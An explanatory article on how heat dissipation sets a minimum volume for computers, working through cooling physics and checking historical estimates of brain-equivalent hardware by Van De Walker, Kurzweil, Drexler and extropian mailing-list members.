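# Heat as a limit on how densely computers can be packed

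## How heat sets a minimum size for a computer

A computer turns nearly all the electrical power it draws into heat. This heat leaves through the machine's surface or in a stream of air or liquid, and each can carry only a limited amount away from a given space. A computer of a given speed and efficiency therefore has a minimum size, which can be much larger than the combined size of its transistors and memory cells. Chip designers face this limit daily. It also matters to people who forecast how far computing can go, because some well-known forecasts start from the amount of hardware that would match a human brain.

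The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both asked when affordable computers would match the brain in raw speed. Carlsmith (2020) describes and partly criticises this line of reasoning in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Human-equivalent hardware here means a computer that can do as many operations per second as the brain does, by some estimate, whether or not anyone has capable software to run on it.

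In an email discussion in June 1999, Raymond Van De Walker estimated that a machine with human-equivalent intelligence could be about the size of a grain of table salt. He counted the brain's neurons, allotted some memory to each, and used a storage density from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1999), in *Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, asked in reply whether the figure allowed for cooling. The total volume of the parts gives a lower bound on the machine's size, but it leaves out the space needed to remove heat, which can take up nearly all of the machine.

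### Why electrical power ends as heat

A logic circuit holds a one or a zero as electric charge on part of a transistor. Switching it means drawing charge from the power supply and later letting that charge run to ground, and the resistance of the wires and transistors turns the energy into heat. Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat, because the computer does no mechanical work and the signals it sends out carry off a negligible share. Most of the heat comes from moving information. In Scientific American's *Engineers Hunt for Ways to Cool Computing* (2012), the IBM cooling engineer Bruno Michel put the losses in a chip's wires at more than ten times the losses in switching its transistors.

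Michel concluded that computers should be more compact because their wires would waste less energy. Making a machine ten times smaller in each direction does cut that waste to a tenth, but it also cuts the volume to a thousandth, so at the same speed each cubic centimetre must shed about a hundred times as much heat.

Power density is the heat given off per unit of volume (1 watt per cubic centimetre is the same as 1 kilowatt per litre). Heat flux is the heat crossing a unit of surface, in watts per square centimetre. Energy per operation is the energy, in joules, that each elementary computing step turns into heat.

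Any ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy per operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

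The reason for the limit is that the basic laws of physics never lose information, while ordinary computing does so constantly. An AND gate that outputs a zero could have received any of three different pairs of inputs, and afterwards nobody can tell which. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, explains that the lost distinction has to reappear as entropy somewhere outside the circuit, normally as heat. (Reversible computing, which keeps the information, can go below the limit if it runs slowly enough.)

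Earley estimates that conventional computers use around 10^8 times this limit per bit, for the sake of speed and reliability. *Introduction to Reversible Computing* gives a smaller figure, about 10^4 kT for the weakest logic signals, presumably because it counts only the energy of a single signal rather than everything a computer uses. It also estimates that a signal needs about 100 kT to be reasonably reliable, since thermal noise corrupts anything much weaker.

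Packing in very small parts would quickly offset the improvement that these gaps leave room for. Lent (2005) considered switches one nanometre across, packed 10^14 to the square centimetre, with a single electron falling through one volt in each switch on every clock cycle. Each switch then releases 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per cycle, only about 56 times the Landauer limit. At a modest one billion cycles per second, a single layer of these switches would give off 16,000 watts per square centimetre. Even if each switch released exactly the Landauer limit, the layer would still give off nearly 290 watts per square centimetre.

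### The volume relation

Let N be the number of operations per second, E the energy per operation, and p the highest power density that the cooling can sustain. The machine gives off N × E watts, so its volume V must satisfy

V ≥ N × E ÷ p.

A computer that performs 10^15 operations per second at 1 picojoule (10^-12 joules) each produces 1 kilowatt of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Recent AI chips use roughly that much energy for a low-precision operation. If the cooling can remove 1 watt per cubic centimetre, the computer must occupy at least a litre. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, the minimum falls to 10 cubic centimetres, or two teaspoonfuls. This calculation leaves out the size of the transistors, which matters only when the parts take up more room than the cooling requires.

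N depends on the task and E on the technology. p is harder to specify because it usually gets worse as the machine gets bigger. Earley's argument for this is geometric. It assumes that a cooling technology can carry at most φ watts through each unit of surface. All the heat the computer gives off has to cross an imaginary wrapper stretched tightly round it, with no dents, so the total cannot exceed φ times the wrapper's area. Folds and fins add surface inside the wrapper, but the heat they pass on still has to cross it.

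For a sphere of radius R, this makes p equal to 3φ/R. A 1-kilowatt computer with 100 watts crossing each square centimetre needs a radius of about 0.9 centimetres and a volume of 3 cubic centimetres. With 1 watt per square centimetre, it needs a radius of 9 centimetres and a volume of 3 litres, so cooling that is a hundred times poorer requires a thousand times the volume. With the same cooling per square centimetre, a computer that gives off ten times the heat needs about 32 times the volume. Very small computers have so much surface for their volume that the size of their parts limits them instead of heat. Earley finds that in a large computer only the equivalent of an outer shell can do ordinary computing, although the interior can still hold memory that gives off almost no heat.

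Building a larger computer is often the right way to deal with heat, but it reduces speed. As Sandberg (1999) explains in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a compact machine is easy to supply with energy but hard to cool, while spreading the parts out makes cooling easier but means signals take longer to travel between them. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a computer whose parts must all stay in step at a billion cycles per second cannot be much larger than a football.

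### Conduction, flowing coolant and radiation

Conduction carries heat through solid material. Picture a solid sphere of radius R that gives off q watts in every cubic metre. The heat produced within some smaller radius r has to cross the spherical surface at r, which makes the flux there qr/3. That flux equals the material's conductivity k times the temperature gradient, and adding up the gradient from the surface to the middle gives

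T(centre) − T(surface) = qR² / 6k.

Silicon has a thermal conductivity of about 150 watts per metre per kelvin at room temperature. A silicon ball 1 centimetre in radius, generating 100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, is about 11 kelvin hotter at its centre than at its surface, which is harmless. With a radius of 10 centimetres, the difference is about 1,100 kelvin. The true figure would be higher, because silicon conducts heat less well as it warms.

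The formula also gives the highest power density for a given temperature difference. If the difference can be at most 50 kelvin, the small ball can run at 450 watts per cubic centimetre and the large one at only 4.5. The large ball gives off only ten times as much heat, although it has a thousand times the volume. A big, dense computer therefore needs coolant inside it, so that heat doesn't have to travel far through solid matter.

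A flowing coolant removes heat at a rate equal to

flow × heat capacity × temperature rise,

with the flow in cubic centimetres per second and the heat capacity in joules per cubic centimetre per kelvin. Water has a heat capacity of 4.2 in these units, the figure in the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, and air at ordinary pressure about 0.0012. To carry off 1 kilowatt while warming by 10 kelvin takes 24 cubic centimetres of water per second, or a mugful every ten seconds. With air it takes 83 litres per second. The difference, a factor of about 3,500, is why large machines have gone over to liquid. Michel reckoned in 2012 that an advanced supercomputer would need a few cubic kilometres of air a day.

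The heat also has to pass from the solid into the fluid. Each unit of surface transfers heat at a rate of h × ΔT, where ΔT is the temperature difference between the solid and the fluid, and h is a coefficient that depends on the fluid and its speed. The same blog post gives h as 10,000 to 100,000 watts per square metre per kelvin for forced convection, in which a pump or fan drives the flow. With a 10-kelvin difference, the fluid can remove 10 to 100 watts per square centimetre. The heat per unit area from Lent's single layer of molecular switches exceeds that by a factor of at least 160. The 1-kilowatt computer needs 10 to 100 square centimetres of surface in contact with the fluid, which an engineer can fit into a small space by cutting many fine channels.

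Cooling channels take up room, and the post includes a simple model of how much. In a spherical machine of radius R, pipes that carry heat from the middle have to pass through every layer outside it, so each layer loses some of its area to pipes cooling the layers inside it. The volume left for computing grows as R², while the total volume grows as R³. A coolant therefore lets the machine get larger before its surface area limits it, but doesn't remove the limit.

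Radiation carries heat away without contact with anything. A perfectly black surface at temperature T, in kelvin, emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8. This is 0.046 watts per square centimetre at 300 kelvin and 0.085 at 350 kelvin, which is about the highest temperature at which a chip runs well. At 350 kelvin, the 1-kilowatt computer would need 1.2 square metres of radiating surface, even if it faced empty space and no warm walls radiated heat back at it.

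Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so heat-resistant materials allow a much larger computer. For a sphere at temperature T that gives off P watts per cubic metre, the largest possible radius is 3σT⁴/P, if something spreads the heat evenly inside. The blog post applies this formula at 3,600 kelvin, roughly where molecular matter melts, and gets a radius of 29 centimetres at 100 watts per cubic centimetre. At 350 kelvin, the radius is 26 micrometres. An existing chip that gives off 100 watts per square centimetre would have to reach about 2,050 kelvin to lose its heat by radiation alone, and according to the Scientific American article, the inside of an ordinary desktop machine would reach several thousand degrees Celsius.

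In a working computer, heat usually goes through several of these steps in turn. DARPA (2023), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, says that heat in a stack of chips moves to the top or bottom of the stack, a transport system carries it away, and it generally ends up in the surrounding air. Every step uses up part of the available temperature difference, so one step with high thermal resistance can leave too little for the others. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Teledyne, HRL move forward on scalable thermal management and heat dissipation* (2026) gives a thermal resistance of 30 degrees Celsius per kilowatt for current methods of moving heat from the surface of a stack to the component that finally disposes of it. For a stack giving off 6.8 kilowatts, that step alone would require a temperature difference of 204 degrees Celsius.

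### Device volume and system volume

The figure of 6.8 kilowatts is the target of a DARPA programme that shows how much the size of a computer depends on what one includes. The device volume is the space taken by the computing and memory parts alone. The system volume adds the power supply, coolant channels, pumps and heat exchangers that those parts need. In CALCE's *PHARENHEITS Program Could Yield Cooler Chip Stacks*, an investigator at HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, describes the task as removing the heat of more than 190 laptop processors from the space of a single processor package. That space is the device volume. The hardware that passes the heat on to the air adds to the system volume, and the goal in DARPA's *Minitherms3D* is to keep that hardware under 0.006 cubic metres, or 6 litres.

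So a design that meets the goal handles at least 1.1 kilowatts per litre of heat-rejection hardware, and the 1-kilowatt computer would need up to 0.9 litres of it. Better chips, however small, reduce that volume only if they give off less heat. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that, for a given airflow and air temperature, the volume of the heat-rejection hardware grows in direct proportion to the heat.

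Michel's figures from 2012 are more extreme. He estimated that as much as 96 percent of a computer's volume was used to transport heat, about 1 percent for communication, and a millionth of one percent for transistors and other logic devices. By these figures, a computer has a hundred million times the volume of its logic, so a forecast that counts only the logic would greatly underestimate the computer's size.

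The right boundary for measuring density depends on what the figure is for. A designer uses the power density of a chip to judge whether the silicon will survive. An operator uses the power density of a rack, the cabinet that holds a data centre's machines, to work out how much computing fits in a room. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers may stand outdoors, but they belong in the total for anyone who wants a machine that works by itself, such as one inside a robot. Density figures hardly ever include the outside air, though every figure in the DARPA programme assumes an unlimited supply of it. Two densities are comparable only if they use the same boundary.

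### How many operations per second match a brain

The remaining number, N, is by far the least certain in the relation for human-equivalent hardware. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based an estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

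Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals instead. He assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), about 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second.

The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because they treat redundancy differently. Bostrom counted every signal at every synapse as work that a computer would have to repeat, and he offered the result as something close to an upper bound. Moravec assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together, and he accepted that his allowance of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was probably too small to simulate a real one. Bostrom thought such savings plausible because large pools of neurons often have to fire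 together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise, and because he saw no reason why the retina should be more wasteful than the rest of the brain.

Both methods are also sensitive to their inputs. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec had earlier scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. With his 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the same method would give 10^12. Carlsmith considers the firing rates used in many synapse counts too high. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Carlsmith cites, assumed about one signal per second where Bostrom had assumed a hundred, and got 10^15.

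Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations per second (arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part) would be enough for the task. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently. He also asks a slightly different question from the older estimates, which is how much computation would be enough with the right software. A better method than the brain's might need far less.

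Much higher estimates assume that finer biological detail matters. Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations for each signal at a synapse, to cover possible processing in a neuron's branches, and reached 10^19. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and reached 10^21. Landauer's principle provides a check on these estimates from outside neuroscience. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. (Carlsmith quotes a published bound of 1.6 × 10^22, which uses too low a value for the minimum energy per erasure.) Erasing a bit is a much smaller step than a floating-point operation, so this limit is loose.

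The table below applies the volume relation to these estimates, assuming 1 picojoule per operation and 1 kilowatt per litre. Like most of the literature, it treats an instruction, a synaptic signal and a floating-point operation as equivalent.

| Operations per second | Source of the figure | Heat | Minimum volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end of the plausible range | 10 watts | 10 cubic centimetres |
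| 10^14 | Moravec, scaled up from the retina | 100 watts | 0.1 litres |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1 kilowatt | 1 litre |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, counting synapses | 100 kilowatts | 100 litres |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 1 gigawatt | 1,000 cubic metres |

Within Carlsmith's plausible range alone, the machine could be as small as a walnut or as large as a refrigerator. The table assumes the same power density at every size, so it understates the size of the larger machines if surface area limits cooling. In that case, a hundred times as many operations need a thousand times the volume.

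## A human-equivalent computer the size of a grain of salt (1999)

Raymond Van De Walker, a computer engineer, made his estimate in a letter to James Halperin, whose book had put a human-equivalent brain into the volume of a blood cell. Van De Walker argued that even advanced nanotechnology couldn't make one that small. In June 1999 he posted the letter to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, after another member asked how he had reached his figure.

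### Counting the parts

Van De Walker started from 10 billion neurons with 300 synapses each, which makes 3 × 10^12 synapses. He described the 300 as the geometric mean of a range from 30 to 10,000, although that mean is about 550. He allotted each synapse one byte of memory to record its strength, because the strengths change as the brain learns. He allotted none for the pattern of connections, generously assuming that it could be built into the wiring or the program.

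The machine therefore had to store 3 × 10^12 bytes. Van De Walker put them on a molecular tape, a chain of carbon atoms with hydrogen or fluorine atoms attached to mark the ones and zeros. He cited the notes to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for a density of roughly 2 gigabytes per cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). At that density the tape fills 1,500 cubic microns.

The processors take up more room. He assumed mechanical computers that run a million times as fast as neurons, so each could serve a million synapses in turn and 3 million computers would be enough. Each had 64 kilobytes of memory for its program. In Drexler's estimates, random-access memory holds 20 megabytes per cubic micron, which makes it a hundred times bulkier than tape. At that density, 305 of these memories fit into a cubic micron, and 3 million of them fill about 9,800 cubic microns. He allowed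 no extra volume for the processors' logic, since he knew of good designs with as few as 7,000 gates. Program memory therefore takes up nearly nine tenths of the machine.

He looked for ways to get rid of that memory and found none. A purely analog machine would need a physical rod of a few thousand carbon atoms for every connection, while the tape stores each synapse in fewer than 50. Circuits built only to run neural networks would be bulkier than the memory they replaced and "more power-hungry", which is the estimate's only mention of power.

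He then allowed for a synapse also needing four bytes for the address of a neuron, and for the tape drives and computers turning out twice as large.

| Version | Tape (cubic microns) | Processors (cubic microns) | Total (cubic microns) | Side of a cube (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per synapse | 1,500 | 9,800 | 11,300 | 22.5 |
| Five bytes per synapse | 7,500 | 9,800 | 17,300 | 25.9 |
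| Five bytes, everything doubled | 15,000 | 19,600 | 34,600 | 32.6 |

The letter contains two errors of a factor of ten. It gives the volume of the processors as 9.8 × 10^4 cubic microns when the arithmetic gives 9.8 × 10^3, but the total uses the right number. The other error led to the comparison with a grain of salt. Van De Walker called 22.5 microns "a quarter-millimeter", which is 250 microns, and then compared the largest version with a crystal of table salt. A salt crystal is about 0.3 millimetres across, so by his own figures even the largest version would be a speck of dust, a tenth as wide as the crystal and with about a thousandth of its volume.

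### What the list made of it

Bostrom put his question about cooling next to the line on the processors. He also corrected the number of neurons to 100 billion, and thought the memory figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high if the brain stores information very redundantly, because reliable hardware might then need much less memory. It could be too low if the branches of a neuron multiply signals as well as add them, because counting synapses would then leave out some of the computation. He thought an uncertainty of "a couple of orders of magnitude" was reasonable.

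Timothy Bates (1999), the member who had asked for the method, objected that the number of neurons should be multiplied by the arithmetic mean of synapses per neuron, which is about 5,000 for Van De Walker's range. He thought the total number of synapses might be as high as 10^15. He also thought one byte was far too little for a synapse, which adds up signals over space and time and responds to several kinds of chemical messenger. He wanted several kilobytes and a small processor for each. At 4 kilobytes for each of 10^15 synapses, the tape alone would fill 2 cubic millimetres, which is small enough to fit on a fingertip but more than a million times the volume of Van De Walker's tape.

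Anders Sandberg, whose own estimates were around two orders of magnitude higher than Van De Walker's, took a middle position. Much of the detail in a real synapse is probably unnecessary, because brains evolved to work in noisy conditions, but learning seems to need more than one byte. Sandberg (1999) also pointed out that the argument against Halperin still holds. Even if the estimate is a million times too small, a brain the size of a blood cell is impossible, and the dispute is only over whether the machine would be closer in size to a small grain of salt or a sugar cube. Heat can only strengthen the case against the blood cell, but it matters to anyone who reads the estimate as a forecast of how small the machine could be.

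### The missing heat calculation

Neither Bates nor Sandberg took up the question of cooling, but it has a fairly simple answer. Treat the smallest version as a ball with a radius of 14 microns, surrounded by still water. All of its heat, P watts, must cross every imaginary sphere drawn around it. At a distance r from the centre the flux is P/4πr², which equals the water's conductivity k times the temperature gradient. Adding up the gradient from the surface of the ball, at radius R, to a point far away gives

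ΔT = P / 4πkR,

where ΔT is the difference in temperature between the surface and the distant water. For water k is about 0.6 watts per metre per kelvin. The inside of the ball is hardly any hotter than its surface, since silicon and diamond conduct heat hundreds of times better than water does.

Bostrom's reply gives a speed of 10^17 operations per second. If each operation released only the minimum heat set by the Landauer limit, the ball would give off 0.29 milliwatts and warm by about 3 kelvin. It would need no pump or channels, and Van De Walker would have been right to leave cooling out. For comparison, Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book on microscopic medical robots, calculates that a living cell 20 microns across produces at most 480 picowatts and warms by 6 millionths of a kelvin. The computer would give off about 600,000 times as much heat as that cell.

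At a thousand times the Landauer limit, which is still less than 1/300,000 of a picojoule, the machine would give off 0.29 watts of heat. The formula then gives a temperature rise of about 2,800 kelvin, far more than enough to boil the water. To keep the rise within 50 kelvin, the machine would have to spread out to a radius of nearly 0.8 millimetres. Its volume would then be about 170,000 times that of its parts, and it would be several times as wide as a real grain of salt.

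At 1 picojoule per operation, the computer gives off 100 kilowatts. The formula gives a radius of 265 metres for a computer cooled by conduction through still water. With pumped coolant removing 1 kilowatt per litre, the computer would still need a volume of at least 100 litres, about nine trillion times what Van De Walker calculated.

How much his omission matters therefore depends on the energy per operation. Up to about 18 times the Landauer limit, where the speck warms by 50 kelvin, the parts determine its size. Beyond that, the radius has to grow in proportion to the heat, so doubling the energy per operation multiplies the volume by eight.

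Van De Walker could fairly have replied that the figure of 10^17 operations per second was Bostrom's. His own 3 × 10^12 synapses, at the hundred signals a second that Bostrom assumed, need only 3 × 10^14. At that speed, the speck would warm by no more than 50 kelvin even if each operation gave off about 6,000 times the Landauer limit. The heat his processors would actually give off is harder to estimate. Freitas reports that a mechanical computer designed by Drexler, with a million gates, would produce about 60 nanowatts. Three million of those would give off 0.18 watts and warm by nearly 700 kelvin, even spread over the larger volume they need. But Van De Walker's processors would have been much simpler, with 7,000 gates each. If heat is proportional to the number of gates, they would give off 1.3 milliwatts in total and warm the speck by 12 kelvin, not counting heat from the memories and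 tape drives. His machine might have worked, but nothing in the letter establishes that.

### Why one speck is easier to cool than many

The speck can run at such a high power density because it is tiny and isolated. With the temperature rise limited to 50 kelvin, a ball 14 microns in radius can run in still water at about 460,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with only 0.9 for a ball 1 centimetre in radius.

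Specks soon lose the advantage when packed together. If n specks form a ball, the heat grows in proportion to n but the radius grows only as n^(1/3), so the temperature rise grows as n^(2/3). At the Landauer limit, one speck warms by 3 kelvin, and 77 stuck together warm by 50. A million would form a ball less than 3 millimetres across, with a calculated temperature rise of more than 27,000 kelvin.

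Freitas works through a similar case in air, which he calls somewhat fanciful. He imagines a ball of tightly packed diamond nanorobots, each running at 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, a density he considers safe for a single device a micron across. Once the ball is more than 0.22 millimetres in radius, it can't radiate its heat away below the temperature at which diamond burns, and it catches fire within about a second and a half. Cutting the power a hundredfold raises the critical radius to 22 millimetres. (The book gives 22 centimetres, another slip of a factor of ten.)

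At larger sizes, moving the coolant makes a large difference. In October 1998, eight months before Van De Walker's letter, John Clark had posted to the same list an estimate that did include power. Leitl (1998), replying to Clark, quotes the figures as half an ounce of matter, mostly carbon, and about 15 watts for 10^13 calculations per second. At the density of diamond, this would make a ball about 2 centimetres across. It would warm by 200 kelvin in still water, but by little more than 1 kelvin in water pumped briskly past it. Leitl objected to the speed, which he thought hopelessly low for a brain, because a good PC of the time, at 10^9 operations per second, was too slow to simulate even one anatomically correct neuron in real time.

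### Kurzweil's cubic inch (2005)

Kurzweil (2005) made a much bolder claim about size, which reached a far larger audience. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that a cubic inch of mature nanotube circuits could have up to a hundred million times the power of a human brain. Nanotubes are carbon cylinders about a nanometre wide, and researchers had already made transistors from them.

In an endnote, Kurzweil allowed each transistor, with its wiring, a cube 10 nanometres on a side, so 1.6 × 10^19 fit in the cubic inch. At 10 million transistors per computer, that makes about 10^12 computers, each doing 10^12 calculations per second. He took this speed from an estimate of the theoretical limit for nanotube transistors. The total is 10^24 calculations per second, which he divided by 10^16 for a human brain, giving 100 million brains. (With 10^19, his figure for simulating every neuron in detail,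 the cubic inch would match only 100,000 brains.) He called the allowance for transistor size conservative and did not include heat in the calculation.

If each calculation erased a single bit at the Landauer limit, the cube would give off 2.9 kilowatts, or 75 watts per square centimetre of surface. Fast-flowing water could just about remove that. But a calculation that keeps 10 million transistors busy erases far more than one bit. If every transistor erased a bit on every clock tick, the cube would give off 46 gigawatts, the output of several dozen large power stations. At 1 picojoule per calculation, it would give off a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity production.

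The calculation can also start from the cooling. At a generous 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a cubic inch can shed 1.6 kilowatts of heat. At 1 picojoule per calculation, that allows 1.6 × 10^15 calculations per second, about a sixth of one brain by Kurzweil's reckoning.

Kurzweil discusses heat later in the same chapter. He recommends using many slow processors in place of a few fast ones, because slower processors can run at a lower voltage and power rises with the square of the voltage. He gives the brain as an example, with its hundred trillion slow connections. This is sound advice, but his figure for the cubic inch assumes that every computer runs at the highest speed the transistors could ever reach. He also says that the slower processors run cooler because they spread the work over a larger area, but the computers in his claim have to fit in a cubic inch.

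Kurzweil accepts that parallel processing will not be enough and turns to reversible computing. He notes that it still releases heat when it sends out an answer or corrects an error, so with one error in every 10^10 operations, the heat falls by a factor of 10^10 at most. That would reduce the 46 gigawatts to about 5 watts, and the cube would be easy to cool. But reversible circuits save energy by running slowly. To reach a hundred million brains, the cube needs both the energy savings of slow reversible logic and the speed of the fastest possible transistors, and Kurzweil's endnote doesn't show that it could have both.

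### How many people fit on the head of a pin (2013)

In October 2013 the question came up again on extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list. Rafal Smigrodzki asked how many copies of another member, Eugen Leitl, would fit into a pinhead 3/16 of an inch across. Keith Henson answered with Drexler's 1986 figure, a cube of about 10 centimetres for one person, and added that "with enough power and cooling" it would run a million times faster than a brain. Smigrodzki was surprised, because a cube that size holds a litre, close to the volume of an actual brain, and he didn't believe that evolution had come anywhere near the limit. Leitl (2013) reproduces the exchange in *Smallest human-equivalent device*.

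He argued that a designed device could take up less space than living tissue because it could run on electric current or light, and would not need the machinery that cells use to extract energy from sugar. In a later message, Smigrodzki (2013) added that some other physical process could surely do a synapse's job in less space, without waiting for molecules to diffuse. Leitl agreed that the brain could be beaten but thought people underrated it. The active part of a synapse is only about 300 nanometres across, and solid circuits would need a lot of room to give each element the 10,000 connections that a neuron can have. He suggested that an equivalent device would take up 1 to 100 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,400 for the brain, but said nobody could know the exact number without testing both.

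Both men reasoned from the size of components. Electricity could replace the sugar chemistry as the power supply, but it would still end up as heat. By volume alone, the pinhead has room for 5 million of Van De Walker's specks. The table below shows how many it could keep cool if each performed 10^17 operations per second. The still-water column allows a temperature rise of 50 kelvin, and the pumped-water column assumes that the water removes 100 watts per square centimetre.

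| Energy per operation | Heat from one person | People per pinhead, still water | People per pinhead, pumped water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 0.29 milliwatts | 3,100 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 times the limit | 0.29 watts | 3 | 250 |
| 1 picojoule | 100 kilowatts | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |

Leitl's range of sizes is more plausible. With the same pumped water on the outside, a ball of 1 cubic centimetre can lose about 480 watts and a ball of 100 cubic centimetres about 10 kilowatts. At 10^17 operations per second, the smaller ball could use about 5 femtojoules (5 × 10^-15 joules) per operation and the larger about 0.1 picojoules, which are 200 and 10 times less than 1 picojoule. If 10^15 operations per second are enough, 1 picojoule per operation would be low enough for all but the smallest sizes in his range.

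## Drexler's water-cooled artificial brain (1986) and nanocomputer (1992)

The figure that Henson quoted in 2013 seems to go back to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's 1986 book on molecular manufacturing, in which machines the size of large molecules would build things by placing other molecules one at a time. The fifth chapter describes an artificial brain with a water pipe bolted to the top for cooling. The chapter's notes, which also appear in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), add up the space the brain's parts would take.

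### A brain in one cubic centimetre

The device copies the layout of a brain, with wires in place of nerve fibres and an electrical switch in place of each synapse. Because a brain's synapses change as it learns, Drexler gave every switch its own mechanical nanocomputer, which would monitor the signals and direct molecular machines to rebuild the switch. Bates asked for much the same thing 13 years later.

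Drexler assumed 10^15 synapses. He estimated that a nanocomputer equivalent to a 1980s microprocessor would take up 0.0003 cubic microns, so 10^15 of them, one per synapse, would fill 0.3 cubic centimetres. He set aside an equal volume for memory, half of it random-access memory and half tape. This gives each nanocomputer about 3.7 kilobytes of random-access memory and 275 kilobytes of tape, whereas Van De Walker allowed one byte per synapse.

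Drexler estimated the volume of the wiring by scaling down the brain, which would roughly fill a box 10 centimetres on a side. The brain's signal-carrying fibres are typically more than a micron thick. A wire could be a hundred times thinner, with a few nanometres of insulation to stop electrons leaking out, so its cross-section would be a ten-thousandth as large. That reduces the volume from 1,000 cubic centimetres to 0.1. The wires would also be about ten times shorter in so small a device, which reduces the volume to 0.01 cubic centimetres. He thought the switches would shrink by a similar factor.

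| Part | Volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|
| 10^15 nanocomputers | 0.3 |
| Random-access memory | 0.15 |
| Tape memory | 0.15 |
| Wires and switches | about 0.01 |
| Total | 0.61, rounded up to 1 |

The wires and switches, which do the fast signalling, account for less than 2 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest is used to model how synapses change.

### Fifteen megawatts in a coffee mug

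Electrical signals travel about a million times as fast as nerve signals, and they have less distance to cover in a smaller device. Drexler concluded that his artificial brain could run more than ten million times as fast as a real one, and that only cooling might limit its speed. He then described what he called a conservative design, which would run a million times as fast as a brain and give off a million times the heat. Every ten seconds, it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year. The machine would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels with circuits along their walls. Cables would bring in 15 megawatts of power, and three tonnes of boiling-hot water would flow out every minute.

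These figures are consistent. Three tonnes a minute is 50 litres a second, and 15 megawatts warms that much water by about 72 kelvin, so water that enters at 20 degrees Celsius leaves at 92. If the mug holds 0.3 litres, the block gives off 50 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, which is 500 times the 100 watts per cubic centimetre that was already generous for Kurzweil's cubic inch.

Whether water can pick up heat that fast depends on the channels. Suppose the block is 8 centimetres across and 6 high, and straight channels take up half of it. The water would then move at 20 metres per second. If each square centimetre of channel wall transfers 100 watts, the block needs 15 square metres of wall, which two million channels 40 microns wide would provide. The circuits would be about 15 kelvin hotter than the water beside them. Forcing water through the channels at that speed takes more than 100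 atmospheres of pressure, and the pump would use around 0.6 megawatts, or 4 percent of what the computer uses. This is physically possible, and Drexler did specify a high-pressure pipe. But the circuits near the outlet would reach about 107 degrees Celsius, some 30 degrees hotter than is good for ordinary chips. Keeping them at 77 degrees would take about five tonnes of water a minute.

With cooling, one cubic centimetre of parts therefore becomes a 300-cubic-centimetre block. (Henson's 10-centimetre cube would have about three times that volume.) The system also needs a way to cool the water or replace it. Heat-rejection hardware that just met DARPA's goal of 1.1 kilowatts per litre would add another 13 cubic metres, about the load space of a large van. The machine would not need this hardware if it could draw its cooling water from a river.

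The same device gives off only 15 watts when it runs at the speed of a human brain. Sapphire conducts about 30 watts per metre per kelvin near body temperature, according to one of the measurements Freitas lists. A solid 1-cubic-centimetre ball of sapphire giving off 15 watts throughout its volume would be about 3 kelvin hotter at the centre than at the surface. Water flowing over the outside at a third of a cubic centimetre per second would carry the heat away and warm by 10 kelvin. The ball could run about 16 times as fast as a brain before its centre became 50 kelvin hotter than its surface. It would need internal channels, and have to grow to make room for them, only beyond that speed.

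So heat limits how fast Drexler's brain can think long before it stops the brain from fitting into a cubic centimetre. Running fast also takes less space for the same amount of thinking. The mug-sized system does the work of a million brains, using 0.0003 cubic centimetres for each, while a million separate cubes running at human speed would fill a cubic metre.

### Whether a million times the heat is too much

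Drexler got the 15 megawatts by multiplying the brain's power consumption by a million, not by analyzing the device. He thought the result might well be pessimistic, and defended this view in his notes with two comparisons.

To reach a given voltage a million times sooner, a wire needs a million times the current. Heat from electrical resistance rises with the square of the current, so it would increase by a factor of 10^12. But copper conducts electricity about 40 million times as well as a nerve fibre, which reduces the increase to 25,000 times the brain's heat, one-fortieth of what Drexler assumed.

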